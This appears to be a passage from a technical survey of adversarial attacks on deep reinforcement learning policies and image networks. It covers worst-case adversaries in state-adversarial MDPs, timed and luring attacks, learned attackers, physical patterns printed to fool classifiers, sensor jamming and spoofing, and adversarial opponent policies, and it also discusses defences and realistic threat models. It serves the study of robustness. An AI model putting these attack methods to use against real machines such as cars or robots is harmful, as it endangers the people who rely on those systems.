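Copying pixels added directions in which no training image ever varies, so the result of that experiment may not be due to the networks alone, even though the content of the pictures stayed the same. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly change together, so the number of independent ways in which real images differ is far smaller than the number of pixels. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated this number with three methods in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers but vary locally in only about 9 to 32 directions. Images of handwritten digits have 784 numbers and vary locally in about 13 to 38 directions. Pong must be an extreme case, since the positions of one ball and two paddles determine nearly everything that changes on the screen.

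Suppose two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, have equal brightness in every training image. The functions *x*₁ + *x*₂ and 51*x*₁ − 49*x*₂ then give identical outputs on those images, and testing on similar images cannot distinguish them. If an attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.01 and darkens the second by 0.01, the first function's output stays the same, but the second's rises by 1.0.

Haldar and colleagues proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks trained to convergence on unperturbed data that form well-separated clusters. In their model, each cluster has a small accidental offset in directions that carry no information. The trained weights come to depend on these offsets. This does no harm on ordinary data, but an attacker can exploit it. The wider the gap between the number of inputs and the number of informative directions, the smaller the perturbation needed. When a perturbation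 is measured by its largest change to any one input, the required size approaches zero as the gap grows. The theorem does not cover deep policies, but it predicts that resolution without useful detail makes a network more vulnerable, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

Shrinking the image is not necessarily a good defense. In another of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on perturbed images balanced accuracy and robustness better with real high-resolution photographs than with reduced copies, because the extra pixels held useful detail.

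### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the patterns an attacker exploits are informative, unlike the directions discussed so far. They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the limit. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

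Their theoretical model, in which two classes have bell-shaped distributions, shows how a classifier can gain a little accuracy and lose most of its robustness. Suppose a strong feature averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a faint feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either feature alone classifies about 97.7% of examples correctly. The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives the strong one a weight of 4 and the faint one a weight of 40. Using both raises accuracy to about 99.8%, but a shift of 0.18 in each feature is then enough to change the classification of a typical example. A classifier that used only the strong feature would need a shift of 1.

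Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in real photographs. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. It scored 63.3% when the new labels had been chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. Only the perturbations had provided helpful information, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real images.

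This would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data would find similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns would work on both. Consistent with this, the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the ones to which perturbations transferred most often.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this account doesn't cover every attack, citing perturbations that other researchers had built without using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. The fragile patterns can also be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

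### What deep policies are sensitive to

Policies have no correct labels, so the definition of a highly sensitive direction has to change before it applies to them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) defines a direction as highly sensitive if a small shift along it greatly lowers the expected return, while a random shift of the same size makes almost no difference.

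Korkmaz computed a sensitive direction from a single frame of an Atari game and added the same shift to every frame of another run. The sensitive directions correlated strongly between frames of a game, and in several cases between different games. In several cases they also pushed the policy towards the same action in different states. Korkmaz takes this as support for the idea that game environments share fragile features, but policies with the same network design may share sensitive directions for that reason alone. Either way, an attacker may need only one calculation for a whole run, whereas Kos and Song made a new one every tenth frame.

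*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compares ordinary Atari policies with ones trained to resist perturbations by the method of Zhang and colleagues. It looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the chosen action, then splits that change into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are differences between neighbouring pixels, and low frequencies are gradual changes across the image. The perturbations for the specially trained policies have more of their energy at low frequencies, so the training shifted the policies' sensitivity towards low frequencies without eliminating it.

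She also blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how much the resulting change in action lowered the Q-value. In the racing game RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was most sensitive to a part of the screen that the player cannot reach. In BankHeist, both kinds of policy were sensitive to an area around the fuel gauge, which makes sense because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive to pixels where the play takes place, while the specially trained policy was sensitive to a grid of pixels with no obvious connection to the game.

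To measure how widely the sensitivity was spread, Korkmaz used the ratio from the linear example, the sum of the values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Squaring it gives an equivalent number of equally sensitive pixels. In Pong, this number was about 2,500 for the ordinary policy and about 4 for the specially trained one. In Freeway, it fell from about 2,900 to about 420. By the linear argument, an attacker gains less from spreading a faint change when fewer pixels matter. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because blacking out a bright pixel changes it far more than the faint perturbations in that argument would, and blacking out a pixel that is already black does not change it.

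*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that some image changes chosen without access to the policy or its training did more damage than perturbations calculated from the policy, while looking more like the original frame. The linear argument alone would not predict this, since it gives the advantage to attackers who know the weights. In the same tests, policies trained for robustness were more fragile than ordinary ones.

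### Policies with few inputs

High-dimensional inputs make a policy easier to mislead, but a policy with small inputs can also be vulnerable. Pattanaik and colleagues lowered the return on cart-pole, where the policy observes four numbers, and on mountain car, where it observes two.

The linear argument explains why the random search did so well. With four inputs, an aligned change is at most twice (√4) as effective as a typical random one, compared with 168 times for the Atari input.

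An attacker usually has to make larger changes when a policy has few inputs. With 25 inputs, as in the motorway policy of Mohan and colleagues, and weights of the typical starting size, 0.2, an ε of 0.034 has the same effect as an ε of 0.001 on the Atari input. A smaller change can still be enough if the policy is very sensitive to one of its inputs or if two actions are nearly tied.

In a small input, each number also tends to mean something. For the car that only has to keep its distance, one of the three numbers is the gap to the car in front. The input has no unused directions or faint patterns to exploit, but an attacker can still change the gap from 30 metres to 40. The false reading looks like an ordinary one, and the car will follow too closely even if its policy responds perfectly to every true reading.

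## How does a small change in what a policy sees become a failed task?

An altered observation does damage by causing the policy to choose the wrong action. That action moves the machine into a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the policy has to continue from there. Often the policy can recover after a few unaltered observations. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as missing the ball in Pong, and others grow with every step. An attacker who keeps altering observations can also plan each error with later ones in mind.

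### The worst that an adversary can do

In the SA-MDP, the policy chooses its action from a false reading, while the next state and the reward depend on the true state *s*. Zhang and colleagues used this model to work out how badly a fixed policy π can do. They write Ṽ(*s*) for the return the policy can expect from state *s* under the most harmful adversary. This value satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

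Ṽ(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of Σ*_a* π(*a* | *ŝ*) Σ*_s′* *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γṼ(*s*′)]

The square brackets hold the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average this over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. The adversary picks the permitted reading *ŝ* that makes the average lowest. That reading appears only in π(*a* | *ŝ*) because it affects only the choice of action.

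The value Ṽ(*s*′) on the right is calculated as if the attack continues. The worst-case adversary may therefore choose an error that does no harm now but leads to a state where the next error does serious harm.

When a task has few states, a computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess of zero for every state and repeatedly putting the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ at 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce it to 1% of its initial size. Nobody can list every possible camera image, so attacks on deep policies have to approximate the worst adversary.

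### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a toy task. Three states, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, form a ring, and the policy can either stay where it is or move to the next state. Moving out of *S*₁ earns a reward of 1, as does staying in *S*₂ or *S*₃. The other actions earn nothing. Without an adversary, the best policy moves in *S*₁ and stays in *S*₂ and *S*₃. It earns 1 at every step, which at a discount factor of 0.99 gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

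Now suppose the adversary may report any state as any other. It reports *S*₁ as *S*₂, and both *S*₂ and *S*₃ as *S*₁. The policy therefore stays in *S*₁, which would have been right in *S*₂, and moves in *S*₂ and *S*₃, which would have been right in *S*₁. Every action is wrong, and the return is zero from every starting state.

A policy that tosses a coin at each step earns 50 on average, with or without the adversary, because its action does not depend on the reading. The table compares returns under the worst adversary.

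| Policy | Starting in *S*₁ | Starting in *S*₂ | Starting in *S*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Eight policies always give the same action for the same reading. Six of them use both actions, so the adversary can reduce each to zero by showing whichever reading triggers the wrong action. The other two are "always stay" and "always move".

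The attack in this example is more severe than most, since an attacker limited to a small ε can usually make a state look only like similar states. The coin toss is also a poor model for a defence, because it resists the attack by ignoring the observations, which halves the return even when nobody is attacking.

### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. This policy needs no memory, because the current state contains everything relevant. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no such policy among those that act only on the current reading.

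They prove this with the toy task. A policy that is best from every starting state would have to earn 100 from *S*₂ and *S*₃, as "always stay" does, so it would have to stay whenever it reads *S*₂ or *S*₃. It would also have to earn something from *S*₁, as the coin toss does, so it would sometimes have to move when it reads *S*₁. But then the adversary can report *S*₂ as *S*₁, which makes the policy sometimes move when it should stay and lowers its return from *S*₂ below 100. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter. Of the four policies in the table, the coin toss is best if the task always starts in *S*₁, and "always stay" is best if it always starts in *S*₂.

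Memory can help, because a false reading may be inconsistent with what came before. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a small grid with a target and several traps. They computed the optimal policy exactly, as a lookup table with no neural network. An adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell repeatedly made this policy run into a trap. A policy with eight memory states, computed against the same adversary, reached the target almost as well as it would have without an attack.

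The grid shows that an attack can succeed against a policy that has no neural network. A more regular network would not have prevented this failure, because the lookup table failed by treating every reading as correct. The memory policy's success is weaker evidence, because the adversary stayed fixed while the solver computed a response to it. An attacker who knew about the memory could change tactics.

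### How much return can an attack take?

Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the loss. It depends on how far a false reading can shift the policy's action probabilities, measured by the *total variation distance* *D*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a policy goes from 90% left and 10% right to 80% left and 20% right, *D* is 0.1. With *D* at its largest over all states and permitted readings, the limit is

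largest loss of return ≤ α*D*, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|*R*|

With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and α is 19,802. The return cannot exceed 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than that. The bound is therefore informative only if *D* is below 100/19,802, or about 0.5%. A shift of 0.1% limits the loss to about 20, but a shift of 1% gives a limit of 198, which is more than the policy could lose anyway.

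The constant is so large because errors can accumulate. At this discount factor, roughly the next 100 steps matter, and a changed action at any of them can affect the roughly 100 steps after it. A small change in behaviour can do real harm when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 per step until it makes a fatal mistake, and nothing afterwards. If an attack raises the chance of that mistake from zero to 0.5% per step, the expected return falls from 100 to about 67. The bound allows a loss of 99, about three times the loss in this example.

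A DQN policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so *D* can only be 0 or 1. The bound guarantees that the policy loses nothing if no permitted perturbation changes its action in any state. But if a perturbation can change the action in even one state, the bound rises to 19,802, whether or not that change does any harm. The bound has been more useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little under perturbation than for predicting losses.

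### Choosing the moment and the destination

The attack of Huang and colleagues altered every frame and treated each one separately. In a run of *L* steps, an attacker who can choose when to interfere has 2*ᴸ* possible schedules, far too many to try. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the search with a simple rule. They attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another:

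*c*(*s*) = max*_a* π(*a* | *s*) − min*_a* π(*a* | *s*) ≥ β

For DQN, they first turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. When *c* reached the threshold β, they computed a perturbation to make the policy take its least preferred action.

An example from Pong shows why a *strategically timed* attack works. At step 25 of one run, the ball was far from the paddle, the policy had almost no preference between actions, and a perturbation did not affect the score. At step 84, the ball was close, and a perturbation changed the action from up to down and the policy missed. Across five Atari games, this attack altered only a quarter of the frames but lowered the reward about as much as altering every frame.

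Kos and Song had timed their attack by the value function, which measures how well the game is going. The preference gap is instead meant to measure how much the next action matters, but it is an imperfect guide because a policy can strongly prefer one action even when the choice has little effect on the outcome.

Lin and colleagues also built a luring attack, which they call *enchanting*, to steer the policy to a state of the attacker's choice. It works in a loop:

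- A network that has learned to predict video frames estimates where different sequences of actions would lead.
- A planner samples many sequences, keeps those that end closest to the target state, and samples again around them.
- The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the policy takes the first action of the best sequence.
- The game returns a new frame, and the attacker plans again from there.

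In three of the five games, the attack reached the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. Replanning after every step lets the attacker recover from failed perturbations and wrong predictions, using the same feedback that a policy normally uses to correct its own errors. The attacker also needs a good model of what happens next, which is easier to learn for a game than for street traffic.

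### Training a network to attack

A planner needs the attacker to choose a destination, but an attacker who only wants the lowest possible return can leave that choice to reinforcement learning. In the SA-MDP, if the policy under attack is fixed, it behaves like part of the environment, so the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. The adversary's actions are the false readings it can choose, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. A worst-case adversary therefore exists, and it needs to know only the current state.

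In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as such an adversary. At each step, the network receives the true state and outputs a change, which the software limits to the permitted size. The policy acts on the altered reading, and the adversary learns from the result. The attacker does not need the policy's weights but has to run the policy many times and know the rewards.

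The group tested the method on four simulated robots with policies trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm. Each policy's input was 11 to 111 numbers describing the robot's body, not images. Each figure is the average return over 50 runs, and all attacks on a given robot used the same ε.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
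|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The attack in the fourth column changes the action as much as possible, whether or not the new action is bad. *Robust Sarsa* first learns the return each action leads to if the policy behaves normally afterwards, then searches for a reading that makes the policy choose an action with low return. The learned adversary also accounts for its own later interference.

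Robust Sarsa brought the Ant and HalfCheetah robots almost to a halt, while the learned adversary made them run backwards, for which they lost reward. On Walker2d, the difference between the two attacks was small compared with the variation between runs.

### Choosing the bad action first

A learned adversary has to output a change for every number in the observation, which is manageable with 111 inputs but very hard with the 28,224 of an Atari policy. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* by separating the choice of a bad action from the search for a perturbation that produces it.

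The PA-AD attack builds on the idea that a false reading matters only because it changes the policy's action probabilities from π(· | *s*) to π(· | *ŝ*). An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker can describe any such change with 18 numbers. A network called the *director* learns by reinforcement which direction to push these probabilities. The *actor*, which is not trained, then uses the policy's weights to find the perturbation within ε that pushes them as far as possible in that direction.

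Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the worst policies an attacker can produce within the limit lies on the outer boundary, so it is enough to search over directions and push as far as possible in each. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states. In practice, the director may learn imperfectly and the actor may miss the best perturbation, so the guarantee does not carry over to a particular trained attack. Unlike the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, PA-AD also needs the policy's weights, although an attacker could compute the perturbations on a substitute policy.

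Sun and colleagues report that PA-AD beat earlier attacks on both Atari games and simulated robots. They attribute the weakness of earlier methods to planning only one step at a time. Such methods block the policy's best action at each moment, while the strongest attack may let the policy do fairly well for a while as it steers the policy toward failure.

### Using the history of the attack

He and colleagues' 2026 attack, the advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), generates each perturbation from the sequence of earlier states, actions and perturbations. A transformer is a network that relates the items in a sequence to one another. AAT uses several lengths of history at once, so each perturbation can fit both the immediate situation and the longer course of the attack.

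AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks, which may be mediocre. To pick out the useful parts, it estimates the *advantage* *A* of each perturbation, meaning how much more harm it does than is usual in that situation. Unreliable estimates can be enormous, so the method compresses them:

*Ã* = *A* / (1 + λ|*A*|)

When λ is 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 100 becomes 0.99. During an attack, AAT predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a matching perturbation in a single pass.

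He and colleagues compared it with other attacks on Breakout. The table gives average scores over ten runs for an attacker who has the policy's weights and for one who works from a substitute. The attack they label S-T appears to be Lin and colleagues' timed attack. TSGE is another attack that trains a separate deceiving policy.

| Attack | DQN, weights known | DQN, substitute | PPO, weights known | PPO, substitute |
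|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| S-T | 58 | 68 | 44 | 69 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 98 | 66 | 100 |
| TSGE | 6 | 44 | 34 | 89 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | 7 | 20 |

AAT did the most damage in three of the four columns and tied with TSGE in the fourth. Its lead is clearest when the attacker lacks the weights. Across all their experiments, He and colleagues report an improvement of only about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks.

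PA-AD did worse here than plain FGSM when the attacker knew the weights, which conflicts with the results of Sun and colleagues. He and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD considering only the current state. But PA-AD's director learns from long-term reward, and the theory of the SA-MDP implies that an ideal adversary needs only the current state if the policy has no memory. The history in AAT may make a good attack easier to learn, or supply information that a few frames do not show. The rival attacks may also have needed more tuning, since He and colleagues ran them all themselves. The table is good evidence that planned attacks can be devastating, but it does not reliably show which planning method is best in principle.

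### When errors grow by themselves

All these attackers interfere repeatedly. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens after a single tiny disturbance. They trained policies with three algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks, ranging from moving a point to making a two-legged figure run. They then ran pairs of simulations that started almost identically and measured how fast each pair drifted apart.

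Their measure is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ₁. A small gap between two runs changes over *t* steps roughly as

gap after *t* steps ≈ initial gap × *e*^(λ₁*t*)

If λ₁ is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially until the gap is as large as the system allows. A system is *chaotic* when nearby runs separate in this way but stay within a bounded region, so a forecast from a slightly wrong starting point eventually becomes useless.

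λ₁ was zero on every task when the controller did nothing, so the simulated bodies did not amplify small gaps by themselves. Under trained policies, it was positive on all four walking and running tasks for all three algorithms. Dreamer V3 averaged 0.161 on the walking task, a rate at which a gap doubles about every four steps and grows ten-thousandfold in 57. This fits one of the SAC examples, where changing the angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees made the runs clearly diverge after about 50 steps and end with very different total rewards.

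A policy can move chaotically and still complete its task. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic at balancing a pole on a cart, with an exponent of 0.025, yet it scored 979 out of 1,000. The cart never settled, but it kept moving within a region where the pole stayed up. Two walkers can also be in very different positions because one is half a stride ahead, even though both are walking well. Young and Pugeault therefore measured the rewards separately. The rewards also diverged on the walking and running tasks, and a policy that did well on average had some bad runs.

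Young and Pugeault changed the true state once and did not tamper with the observations. An observation attack could plausibly have a similar effect, because a false reading leads to a slightly different action, which shifts the true state, and the gap can then grow in the same way. They did not build an attack that exploits this. Their systems had 4 to 18 state variables, so the results also do not show how common chaos is among policies that work from images.

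### When feedback corrects the error

On the simpler tasks of moving a point to a target, balancing the pole and swinging it up, SAC and TD3 instead made λ₁ negative, so a small error died out. Young and Pugeault point out that these tasks reward holding the system in one place, so training encourages the policy to cancel every deviation. Training on artificially shifted camera views similarly taught NVIDIA's steering network to correct deviations. Kos and Song's Pong policy also recovered when they altered only every tenth frame.

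A steady attack is harder to correct than a brief one. Suppose feedback removes 5% of any deviation at each step. A single deviation shrinks to a tenth of its size in 45 steps. If an attacker adds a deviation of size δ in the same direction at every step, the total levels off at δ/0.05, or 20δ. If the direction is random at each step, the deviations partly cancel and the typical total is only about 3δ. The task fails if the total exceeds what the machine can tolerate.

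The results for the simulated robots are consistent with this. Random noise at every step reduced Ant's return by about 7%, while a learned adversary with the same ε made it run backwards. Feedback explains only part of the difference, because calculated perturbations also change each action more than random ones do.

A policy that recovers well from small errors can still fail under constant attack. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a policy that kept a pendulum upright and normally scored a perfect 1,000. When they falsified its readings at every step, its score fell to 92. They allowed large changes, up to 0.3 on a normalised scale, so the result does not show that faint ones would have been enough. Young and Pugeault found that SAC and TD3 were stable after one small disturbance on this kind of task, but such stability did not protect the pendulum policy from large errors at every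 step.

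## Can an attacker change what a real machine sees?

Researchers have changed what real machines see by using printed objects and stickers. The best-documented successes are against networks that recognise objects, and fewer involve networks that choose actions. An attacker who cannot reach a machine's software can put a pattern in front of its camera, interfere with a sensor, or behave in a way that confuses the policy. These methods give much less control over the observation than editing its numbers directly.

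### Altering data inside the machine

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can change the sensor's readings before they reach the network. That takes access to the machine's computer or to the link between it and the sensor. Knowing the network's weights helps, but an attacker without them can use a substitute network or a learned adversary instead. Distance, viewing angle and lighting don't matter, because the attacker changes the readings after the sensor has recorded them. Rounding to 8 bits can still erase the smallest changes.

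An attacker's main obstacle is gaining access to the machine's observations. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker usually can't edit them. Pedestrians and other drivers can affect what a car's camera records, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or remove a building from the image.

An intruder who gets in might alter the observations instead of the steering commands if the commands pass through a better-protected computer, or if the intruder wants the failure to look like the policy's own mistake. The evidence for this kind of attack so far comes from games and simulated robots. It measures how much harm an intruder could do, but not how hard it is to get in.

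### Placing a pattern in the scene

Anyone can print a pattern and leave it where a camera will see it. The pattern can have strong contrast, so rounding does not remove it, but the attacker no longer controls the pixels directly. The pattern's size and shape in the image depend on where the camera is, and at twice the distance it covers a quarter as many pixels. Its colours depend on the printer and the light.

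Ordinary perturbations cope badly with this. As Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, recount, earlier researchers had fooled a classifier with printed images photographed almost head-on, but such images often stopped working after small changes of viewpoint. Their own method, *expectation over transformation*, searches for one pattern that works on average over many simulated views. If *x* is the original appearance of an object, *x*′ the altered one and *y* the wrong class that the attacker wants, the search maximises

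average over *t* of [log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

Each *t* is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in distance or brightness. The first term rewards patterns that the network assigns to the wrong class after the transformation. The second penalises visible differences *d*, with weight λ.

Suppose there are three equally likely views. One pattern gives the wrong class a probability of 99% from the front but only 1% from each side, so its average log probability is −3.07. Another gives it 60% from all three views, so its average is −0.51. An attacker who considered only the front view would choose the first pattern, while one who maximised the average would choose the second.

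For solid objects, the transformations include rendering the object in three dimensions. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, lighting and inaccurate printing. They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball meant to be classified as "espresso".

| Test | Views given the chosen wrong label | Views labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 96.4% | 0.9% |
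| 200 altered 3D objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled the unaltered prints correctly every time. These results show that a physical object can mislead a network from many angles. However, a pattern that has to work from a wider range of angles generally requires a larger change to the object, and larger changes are easier to notice.

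Athalye and colleagues had access to the classifier's weights and tested it on each photograph separately. A policy in a closed loop receives a series of related views, and its actions affect which ones come next. An attacker cannot time a fixed pattern for the critical moment or change it when the policy starts to recover, as was possible in the planned attacks on simulated robots. But the pattern may push the policy in the same direction the whole time it is in view, and a steady push is hard to correct through feedback.

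### When the weights are secret

Manufacturers rarely publish the networks in their products, so an attacker usually has to calculate a pattern on a substitute network and hope it also works on the real one. This transfer is harder than in the Atari experiments, where the substitute and target shared a network design and a simulator. A commercial system may differ from the substitute in its design, training data, camera and the software that processes the network's output.

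*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how well published attacks transfer to the sign recognition in four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, substitute network, sign and car. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

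The low average understates the risk from a patient attacker. Some of the attacks worked every time against a particular function of one car. Somebody who can buy or rent the same model could try several patterns and use only one that works. The low average is reassuring mainly about attackers who can't test patterns beforehand or who want a single pattern that fools every make.

### Disturbing the sensor

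A sensor can also give a false reading without any change to the scene or the software. Strong light can blind a camera. Sound can shake the vibrating parts of some motion sensors, and a radio transmitter can drown out or imitate the signals a radar or satellite-navigation receiver expects. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on *jamming*, which makes a sensor useless, and *spoofing*, which makes it report something false. The research covers cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

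The attacker needs to understand the sensor, and jamming may require no other knowledge. Spoofing takes more skill, since the false signal has to resemble a real one and arrive at the right time. To exploit a particular weakness in the policy, the attacker would also need its weights or a good substitute. Power, range and the difficulty of aiming at a moving machine limit the attack. A second type of sensor may expose the false reading if the machine compares the two sensors' readings and gives more weight to the accurate one.

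Experiments of this kind show that a sensor can report something false. They don't show how the whole machine would respond, which depends on the policy and any checks around it. Some false readings, such as an overstated gap to the car in front, would lead to the wrong action as easily with a simple formula as with a neural network.

### Winning by behaving oddly

The last route is for the attacker to act in the same environment as the policy and behave in ways the policy responds to badly. The attacker tampers with nothing, and the policy's sensors report this behaviour accurately.

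Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in contests between simulated robots. Each robot observed the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims were strong players that had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The group kept each victim's policy fixed and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training time. The adversary could play the victim an unlimited number of times but had no access to the victim's weights.

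In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was losing because of what it observed. They hid the opponent's movements from it by fixing the opponent's reported position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time but lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, because seeing the opponent helps in an ordinary game. They also tried blockers that moved at random or not at all. These blockers won less than 1% of the time in this game, so unusual behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner.

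The attack was less reliable when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo contest between humanoid robots, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues also compared humanoid sumo with the same game between four-legged "ants". The adversary won much more often as a humanoid, where its joint positions contributed 24 numbers to the victim's observation, than as an ant, where they contributed 15. This is consistent with the idea that larger inputs are easier to exploit, but it is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only two body types and a four-legged robot is harder to knock over than a two-legged one regardless of what it observes.

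Training the runner further against the adversary in You Shall Not Pass cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first had originally, but they did it by lying where the runner would trip over them. That is more a physical obstacle than an observation attack, so the extra training may have closed off at least the easiest ways to confuse the runner.

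An adversary may not need to take part in the contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to damage or delay other players in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a simple driving simulator. They report that the bystanders lowered the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% on a simulated motorway and by 40% at a junction. Some of this may be ordinary obstruction, since a bystander that gets in the way changes the true state as well as the observation.

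Both studies took place entirely in simulation. Millions of practice steps against a real car would be slow and conspicuous, so an attacker would need to practise on a copy of its policy or a close imitation. A person or machine would then have to reproduce the learned behaviour. Keeping the policy fixed was realistic, though. As Gleave and colleagues note, engineers commonly test a safety-critical policy and then freeze it, so a weakness stays in place until the next update.

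### Are researchers studying the wrong attacker?

Most of the theory in this field assumes that an attacker starts with a true observation and can change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that hardly any real attacker faces this limit. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need to make an input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write messages from scratch instead of slightly altering existing ones.

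A well-known example is the stop sign. Making a subtle pattern that fools a car takes effort and expertise, and the pattern might not transfer. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down is easier and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes can fail when an attacker is free to make larger ones. They tested a network that reads handwritten digits. Its defence had withstood many attacks by other researchers, who could change each pixel only by up to a fixed amount. Changing only the background, by any amount, fooled the network every time. Even drawing a line across the digit at a random angle usually fooled it within about six tries.

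Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make a similar case from computer security, where they say attackers rely on simple tactics. The slides for Apruzzese and colleagues' 2023 talk on the paper describe about 9,000 phishing pages that a commercial deep-learning detector was uncertain about in July 2022. Most looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the group found tricks known for decades. They argue that an attacker chooses the cheapest method that works, and that researchers seldom count the cost of human labour. They acknowledge in the slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in the paper's title.

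*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders cannot see these systems' weights and usually cannot query them. But an attacker without gradients may still search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who tries random changes and keeps the best. Gradients make such a search faster, but the weakness exists whether or not the attacker uses them.

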